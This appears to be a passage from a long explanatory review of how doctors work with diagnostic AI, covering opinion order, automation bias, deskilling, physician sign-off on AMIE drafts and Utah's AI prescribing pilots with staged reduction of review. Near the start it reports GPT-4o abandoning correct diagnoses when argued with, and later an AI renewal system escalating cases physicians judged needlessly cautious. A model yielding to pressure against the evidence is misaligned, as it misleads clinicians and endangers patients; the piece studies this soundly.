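A doctor who disagrees with the AI can also argue with it, as the synthesis invited physicians to do. Lopez and colleagues simulated this. When a model had chosen the wrong diagnosis, they argued for the right one, and when it had chosen the right diagnosis, they argued for a plausible wrong one:

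| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time it was challenged, so persuading it doesn't help a doctor judge whether she is right. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to switch when the doctor was right as when she was wrong, so a change in its answer is some evidence that she is right. But it also kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers after being given a good argument for the right one.

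If a model tends to agree with what it is told, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its opinion before sharing the doctor's. They recommend using a model that rarely changes its answer for a second opinion rather than debating with it. Newer models may behave differently from both kinds, but a hospital can send any model the case without the doctor's answer.

The AI can finish its analysis before the doctor starts writing, and the software can hide the result until she has committed to an answer. When the AI forms its opinion can therefore be separated from when the doctor sees it, though the Everett trial tied the two together. The remaining question is whether she does better if she sees the AI's opinion before then.

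### Doctors who commit first agree with the AI less

An earlier experiment, reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), tested this with software that analysed the images without using the radiologists' findings in either arrangement. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

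Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who gave their own opinion before seeing them. The gap looks small because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about those. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The software showed a red flag only when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings at 59% and 61% should look much alike, so the researchers could isolate the flag's effect by comparing findings on either side of the threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who committed to their own opinion first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Much of the jump in the first group therefore came from the flag rather than from anything in the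 X-ray.

This extra agreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, so that the panel's verdict is most reliable, accuracy was:

| | AI visible from the start | Radiologist commits first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, showing the AI's results early raises accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, showing its results early raises accuracy overall when 2*a* is greater than 4(1 − *a*), or when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI in this study was right about 94% of findings overall, and accuracy was slightly higher when its results were shown early (91% against 90%). The study had so few radiologists that all of these differences in accuracy are uncertain, so the calculation is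 more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for setting an exact threshold.

Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice mostly ignored that advice, and were no better at judging it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They had anchored on their first opinion. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were about half as likely to want a colleague's opinion on a finding they had reported but the AI had not flagged (6% against 11%).

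For findings that needed urgent care, seeing the AI early made almost no difference to how often radiologists accepted its flags (67% against 65%), perhaps because they looked harder at those findings. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so committing first took no longer overall.

### Two studies that found the opposite

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025), Yin, Ngiam and colleagues tested the same two orders on physicians who spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Physicians were most accurate when they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, less accurate when the advice came with the case, and least accurate without AI. Physicians who diagnosed first were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, which the veterinary radiologists failed to do.

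The kind of advice may explain the contrast. The radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, which gave them nothing to weigh against what they had already decided. The physicians in Yin and colleagues' study saw the AI's reasoning, and the researchers attribute the better results partly to closer engagement with it. In the Everett trial, the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion could also read its reasons, and they often changed their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Thinking aloud may also have helped, since it is harder to skip an argument while describing one's thoughts to a researcher.

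The other contrary result comes from Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. They tested their language model, PULSE, which searches the medical literature, on 82 cases of rare hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after reading PULSE's output, which the researchers call serial use. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

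The two arrangements gave similar accuracy. The top diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases for the serial doctors and 45% to 62% for the concurrent ones, while PULSE alone was right in 57%. But this time the doctors who had gone first ended up closer to the AI. The reported percentages also give a range of loss and correction rates for the individual doctors:

| | Serial | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
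| Loss rate (AI right, doctor's final answer wrong) | 9–21% | 13–43% |
| Correction rate (AI wrong, doctor's final answer right) | 0–9% | 9–40% |

The serial doctors kept most of PULSE's right answers and corrected almost none of its errors. The concurrent doctors kept fewer of its right answers but corrected more of its errors, so their accuracy was about the same.

Huang and colleagues conclude that serial use pulls doctors toward the AI's opinion, while concurrent use preserves their independence. That is a lot to infer from 11 doctors split into two groups, especially since the paper describes no random assignment. The difference from the veterinary study may also have more to do with the doctors' confidence than with the order of the opinions. Junior specialists got only about a third of these cases right unaided, so they had little reason to defend a first guess, whereas a radiologist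 looking for something she sees every week has much more reason to defend hers.

### What happens when the two disagree

If the doctor gives the first opinion, the benefit depends on what she does when the AI disagrees. Liu and Wu (2026) varied that step in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They analyzed answers from 96 physicians in China, each of whom diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam. Every physician answered first, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2, and could revise the answer if the two diagnoses differed.

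The researchers randomly assigned physicians to four groups. The first group was told that the physician was fully responsible for the result, and the second that the physician and the AI's developers were equally responsible. The third group saw reminders about responsibility when a physician disagreed with the AI. The control group received no statement or reminder about responsibility.

| | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
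|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% | 38 points |
| Reminder at disagreement | 72% | 4 points |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (confidence interval 4 to 21). Telling physicians that they alone were responsible had no clear effect. Sharing responsibility equally made their confidence a much worse guide to whether they were right, and may also have lowered their accuracy.

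Physicians in both the shared-responsibility and reminder groups were more willing to change their diagnosis than those in the control group. Yet the shared-responsibility group had the lowest accuracy and the reminder group the highest. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility check the AI less carefully, but they didn't measure this.

The study needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its result. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the published results don't include GPT-5.2's own accuracy on the ten cases. If GPT-5.2 was nearly always right, as one might expect on exam questions, more revision should have helped both groups. The journal's editor also advised caution because the researchers entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards, although they had filed their analysis plan elsewhere before it began.

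An experiment outside medicine shows more clearly which corrections people accept. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their own answer. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. They could therefore tell good corrections from bad ones to some extent. Their overall performance was not significantly different from that of people who always saw the advice.

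### Matching the order to the likely error

Showing the AI's opinion first is most useful when the doctor's likely error is not thinking of the right diagnosis. A resident may not think of a rare hormonal disease, and an early suggestion lets her consider it before she settles on another diagnosis. The AI also needs to be much more accurate than she is on that kind of case, and a wrong suggestion should be easy to rule out, for example with a blood test.

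The doctor should commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's if the greater danger is that a plausible wrong answer will mislead her. This applies when she is about as good as the AI, when a false alarm leads to surgery or another risky procedure, or when the AI is new to the hospital and nobody knows how often it errs there. The danger depends on how accurate the AI's advice is when it is likely to change her mind, which can be far below its overall accuracy. The veterinary AI was right about 94% of findings, but only 52% of its flags were correct.

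A drawback of having the doctor answer first is that she may then dismiss everything the AI adds, as the veterinary radiologists mostly did. The remedy is to make her address the disagreement by showing her the AI's reasons and asking her to choose between the two answers. PRAIM's alerts, which mark the suspicious area, come close to this. A language model can do the same if it analyzes the case before receiving her answer, though a synthesis it writes afterwards could still be biased toward her view.

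Having the doctor give the first opinion seems to add only a modest amount of time. Physicians in the Everett trial took 688 seconds per case when they went before the AI and 631 when they went after it, a difference that chance could explain. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to about a minute and a half and made it statistically significant.

Patients, and perhaps jurors, may also care whether the doctor or the AI goes first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read descriptions of consultations and trusted a doctor less if she used AI to help with a diagnosis. This loss of trust disappeared if she made her own assessment before looking at the AI's output. Whether or when she used AI had much less effect on their willingness to follow her advice.

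## What doctors do when the AI is wrong

A doctor who forms her own opinion first can check the AI's advice against it. Researchers can't easily learn from ordinary practice how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes, because these are uncommon and may take years to come to light. They therefore give doctors deliberately wrong advice or collect cases that a real AI got wrong.

### Mammograms with planted errors

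Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the grades. The first ten grades were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | All 40 (calculated) |
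|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as they would have by copying it. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. A wrong grade doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about the patient, though, since grades 1 and 2 both mean she needs no further tests.

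Because the researchers invented the AI, they could choose which scans got wrong suggestions. A real AI tends to make mistakes on difficult scans, which radiologists might misread even without it. If the 12 scans with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest, the gap between the first two columns comes from the suggestions.

But that gap of 37 to 60 points combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones, because nobody graded the scans without a suggestion. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of scans correctly unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

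The high share of wrong suggestions also makes the effect hard to apply to a clinic, as Sánchez warns. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, a 60-point gap would lower overall accuracy by only three points. However, a radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion on almost every third scan has plenty of chances to become suspicious, but might stop checking if errors appeared on only one scan in a hundred, much as people miss more targets when targets are rare. AI errors would therefore probably reduce average accuracy less in a clinic than in the experiment, but a radiologist could be more likely to follow any particular error.

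### Errors from a real product

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline, which is how the same readers perform without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product from Lunit. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

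The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Their specificity for healthy women whose scans the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%, meaning that they correctly cleared more of these scans with AI than without it.

The scores on the marks may explain this. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy scan with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. That would also have lowered their sensitivity, so some of the 32-point fall may have nothing to do with the missing marks.

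False marks are at least easy to check. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a scan, the share of readings that called it completely unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each experience level had only three readers and 30 readings, but the result is consistent with the mammography study. An expert can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark for her to check.

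### A biased model that showed its workings

Regulators have hoped that doctors would catch more AI errors if the AI's output came with an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians reviewed each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's acute respiratory failure.

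Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw the AI's predictions with a heat map, a colored overlay on the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model.

| | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Confidence interval |
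|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might help a little but clearly didn't undo the harm.

The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. When a biased model was responding to age, its map highlighted the bones, which are less dense in old people, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another model associated heart failure with being overweight, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its map highlighted body fat. But a heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model. It is a lot to expect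 a clinician who is trying to diagnose a patient to notice that bones can't show pneumonia, work out that the model is really estimating age, and then disregard a probability she has already seen.

Heat maps don't seem to add much when the AI is good either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

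Explanations in words may work differently, because a doctor can compare them with what she knows. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that clinical experience protected the physicians.

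### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

Qazi and colleagues, whose first trial in Pakistan found a large benefit from GPT-4o, ran another to see what happens when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

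Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group without the errors and 73.3% in the group with them, an adjusted difference of 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The adjusted difference for the leading diagnosis was 18 points.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the drop on the altered cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. The physicians would then have scored a little under 60% on the altered cases.

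Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but their design can't establish that. Like Dratsch and colleagues, they compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. A physician who spotted every planted error and then solved the case alone would still have scored lower than a colleague who was given good advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, trained doctors without GPT-4o averaged only 42.6%. The cases may not have been equally hard, but the comparison leaves open whether the errors made physicians do worse than they would have unaided. As in the first trial, all participants had the training, so its effect is unknown.

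### Physicians who saw the evidence against the AI

Doctors in these studies had to find the AI's errors by examining the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), participants could instead detect them from patients' outcomes. The two online experiments included a total of 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients who had a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

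The patients' classification had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labeled high sensitivity | Labeled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
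| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels also made it harder for physicians to tell whether the AI was right. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. Treated patients in both groups had the same 70% recovery rate, so she would have seen about 19 recoveries among the "high" patients and 12 among the "low" ones. Anyone who compared the number of recoveries instead of the rates would conclude that the AI was right. She also had only about three untreated "high" patients to compare with the treated ones.

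The AI's labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the groups, but not for everything in the table. People often credit a useless drug when most patients get better anyway, which would explain why even the "low" ratings in the second experiment were far above zero. No participants saw the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments don't show that physicians trust AI in particular. Participants also had only the label to go on at first, whereas a real doctor would know the patient's history.

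### Why doctors follow a wrong answer

A doctor might miss a cancer because she searches less carefully when the AI has marked nothing. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that, on scans where the AI had missed the cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. The rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity almost halved. But the rate is an average over the whole scan and could hide a failure to look at the cancer, so a better test is whether the reader's gaze landed on it. If it did, she saw the spot and decided it was harmless. Searching less isn't always bad. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent less time on the unsuspicious parts of the breast and detected cancer more accurately.

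If doctors anchor on the AI's answer, the order of opinions would matter even if they searched just as hard. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and the veterinary radiologists in the earlier experiment did the same. But seeing the answer early can also lead doctors to stop searching sooner, so either explanation could account for the effect of order. Researchers could test for anchoring by giving doctors a suggestion that they know a computer picked at random. Doctors would have no reason to trust it, so if their answers still moved toward it, the cause would be anchoring.

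Doctors may also defer to an AI because they believe it is an expert. Testing this requires keeping the advice and its accuracy the same and changing only its stated source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) ran an experiment along these lines in *AI adoption by human experts*. In it, 372 Danish primary care physicians judged cases of possible urinary infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal.

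It can also be perfectly reasonable to follow an AI that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a case has two possible answers, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, then when they disagree:

chance that the AI is right = 0.2*a* ÷ (0.2*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*))

After seeing ten right answers in a row, as Dratsch's radiologists did, she might put *a* at 90%. If that were correct, the AI would be right in 69% of their disagreements, and she should follow it. But its true accuracy is 70%, so it would be right in only 37% of them, and she should keep her own answer. She reasons the same way in both cases, so her error comes only from overestimating the AI's accuracy.

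If this is what doctors are doing, they should rely on the AI less as they learn about its errors. The evidence is mixed. The dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study, who learned the right answer after each image, followed a more accurate AI more often. The physicians in the drug experiments had 60 outcomes to learn from and still believed the labels. Their task was harder because they had to compare recovery rates in four groups of patients instead of being shown the right answer.

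### Remedies tested on clinicians

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users the AI's confidence in each output, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Tests of these ideas have been fairly discouraging. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probability for every finding and were no more accurate on average. Liu and Wu found no clear benefit from telling physicians they were fully responsible, though a reminder at the moment of disagreement seemed to help.

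In screening, a low confidence score can help a reader dismiss a false mark, but scores don't help with a cancer that the AI has missed, because it has no mark and so no score. Lowering the threshold for marks would reduce these misses, and Taib and colleagues favor reducing misses because readers can dismiss false marks. But readers in their study took longer on scans with more marks, with a median of 34 seconds on those with four or more and 25 seconds on those with none.

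Making the doctor commit to an answer first has better support, from both Xu's results and the veterinary experiment, although the veterinary radiologists then also ignored most of the AI's good advice. Training is largely untested as a protection against errors. Practice with feedback on cases that the AI got wrong would be worth testing. Dratsch's radiologists instead prepared with ten cases that the AI got right.

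### Losing the skill to work without AI

Besides following individual wrong suggestions, doctors who use AI for months might get worse at working without it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience.

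The share of these unaided colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

This before-and-after study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same winter. The later patients were slightly younger, for instance, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The later figure doesn't even include the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the AI arrived.

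The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is lower than their rate before they had AI, even though randomized trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight points. Either the doctors lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI. The second explanation seems more likely to me, at least for part of the fall.

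Doctors with decades of experience would also have had to lose their skill within three months, while still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. Their habits could change that fast if they had started waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching. Switching the AI off for good would help distinguish a changed habit from a lost skill, because the habit should fade within weeks and the skill would take longer to rebuild.

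It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods. But these are so uncommon that the study could have failed to detect a fall of almost half in that rate.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless unless the AI is unavailable or wrong, and recommend regular practice with it switched off and separate checks on performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and two coauthors say their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They add that if deskilling is real, trials may have exaggerated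 the benefit of AI, because doctors in the unaided groups could have been performing below their usual standard.

Later evidence hasn't settled whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. Long-term observation of other doctors using AI in colonoscopy has found no decline in detection and no sign of deskilling, but larger and longer studies are still needed.

Some lost skills may stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they rarely need to. His example is less reassuring for doctors whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because they still need the skill the AI has taken over.

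## AI does the consultation and a doctor signs it off

In this arrangement, the AI interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan. A doctor then approves, edits or rejects the draft, often without speaking to the patient. A doctor who uses AI as an assistant, by contrast, usually still questions the patient herself.

Some services have doctors supervise the AI live. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes, so a doctor has to be available during every conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which the doctor reviews the finished conversation when she has time.

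### Sixty consultations with actors

The AI is a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, built on the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It takes the patient's history by text, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to tell them apart, and gives the patient a summary to correct. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The doctor sees both, along with the full transcript. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

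Actors played 60 patients, and each case ran three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians then rated the results.

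| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An AI grader produced the diagnosis scores, but the physicians' ratings showed a similar pattern. The setting suited AMIE, because doctors rarely interview patients by text. Many doctors also learn to share their thinking as they go, so being told not to discuss the diagnosis may have made the task harder for them. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google's parent company, say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The results for the reviewing doctors are more useful here, because they show what a human check added to the AI's drafts.

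### The edits rarely improved the diagnosis

The raters compared each note before and after editing. By the reported percentages, editing improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. It improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases and the other clinicians' in ten.

When a draft is already good, a reviewer can do little to improve it and could easily make it worse. The ratings may also undervalue some of the editing. Reviewers often cut AMIE's long notes, including its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater might mark down the shorter version. The reviewers' edits improved the follow-up plans but made the choice of tests worse. Reviewers also consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder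 inflammation as less likely.

The raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7% that there was too little information to send one. Decisions on the human clinicians' drafts were rated even worse, so the problem wasn't specific to AI. The reviewers had no training in the task, and some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient.

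Reviewing a case took a doctor about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the figure is approximate. Reviewing AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' drafts, probably because AMIE's contained more text.

A reviewer can also judge only what the conversation brought out. AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% in the two human groups. A good clinician need not ask about all of them, but a note may look complete even when an important question was never asked. Similarly, plans from the Nigerian clinics looked better on paper than they did to doctors who had examined the patients.

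### Prescriptions for real patients in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI services under temporary exemptions from state rules. The first prescribing pilot was Doctronic's, in which an AI handles prescription renewals for 191 common drugs. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

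Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

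The second review could only raise the score, because it didn't cover renewals that the first physician had approved. The 97% therefore doesn't account for errors she missed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and the company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare patients a needless delay. But the results so far come from the cautious version, and a version that approves more could make more mistakes, so physicians would need to check it again.

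In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That answers the worry about the first phase, but the first phase is meant to justify dropping such review later. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected to this in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

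A newer pilot goes further. Nolla Health's AI, which began treating patients in October 2026, diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions. An adult answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and the AI chooses from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. Oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

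| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has prescribed |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's last stage as a weekly review of a sample. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

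### What a clean sample can rule out

Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first hundred patients were "really critically important". A hundred cases can reveal a common problem, but they say little about a rare one. If a share *p* of prescriptions contain an error, then:

chance of finding no errors in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)^*n*

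If the AI makes errors in 3% of cases, there is about a 5% chance that 100 cases will contain none. So if physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or one patient in 33. The highest plausible error rate after a run of cases with no errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. That is 0.6% after 500 cases and one in 1,000 after 3,000.

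The 95% agreement rule is looser, because it allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases. An AI that physicians would disagree with in 8% of cases in the long run would still pass about 18% of the time. Some disagreement between doctors is also normal, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, asks companies to report both how often the AI and its reviewers disagree and how often human reviewers disagree with each other. Nolla uses two independent physicians in the first stage, which should supply that comparison.

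Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide a problem. Doctronic was originally due to leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, which could have included only a handful for some drugs. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs.

In the third stage, most errors reach patients without a physician seeing them. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten contain a serious error. A 10% sample would include one of the ten on average, and in about a third of months it would include none. If a software update doubled the errors to 20, the sample would include two on average, and nobody could tell that increase from chance in a single month.

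Random sampling therefore helps estimate the error rate over time but does little to protect individual patients. Nolla's review of every side effect protects them more, as do its weekly check-ins, which refer patients who aren't improving to a clinician. These checks may well be enough for mild acne, since an unsuitable cream seldom does lasting harm. They would be a poor safeguard for a drug that could kill one patient in 500, because the first sign of a problem might be a death.

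### What the signature is worth

These calculations all assume that the physician catches every error in the drafts she reviews. If she catches only half, the true error rate could be about 6% even if she finds no errors in 100 drafts.

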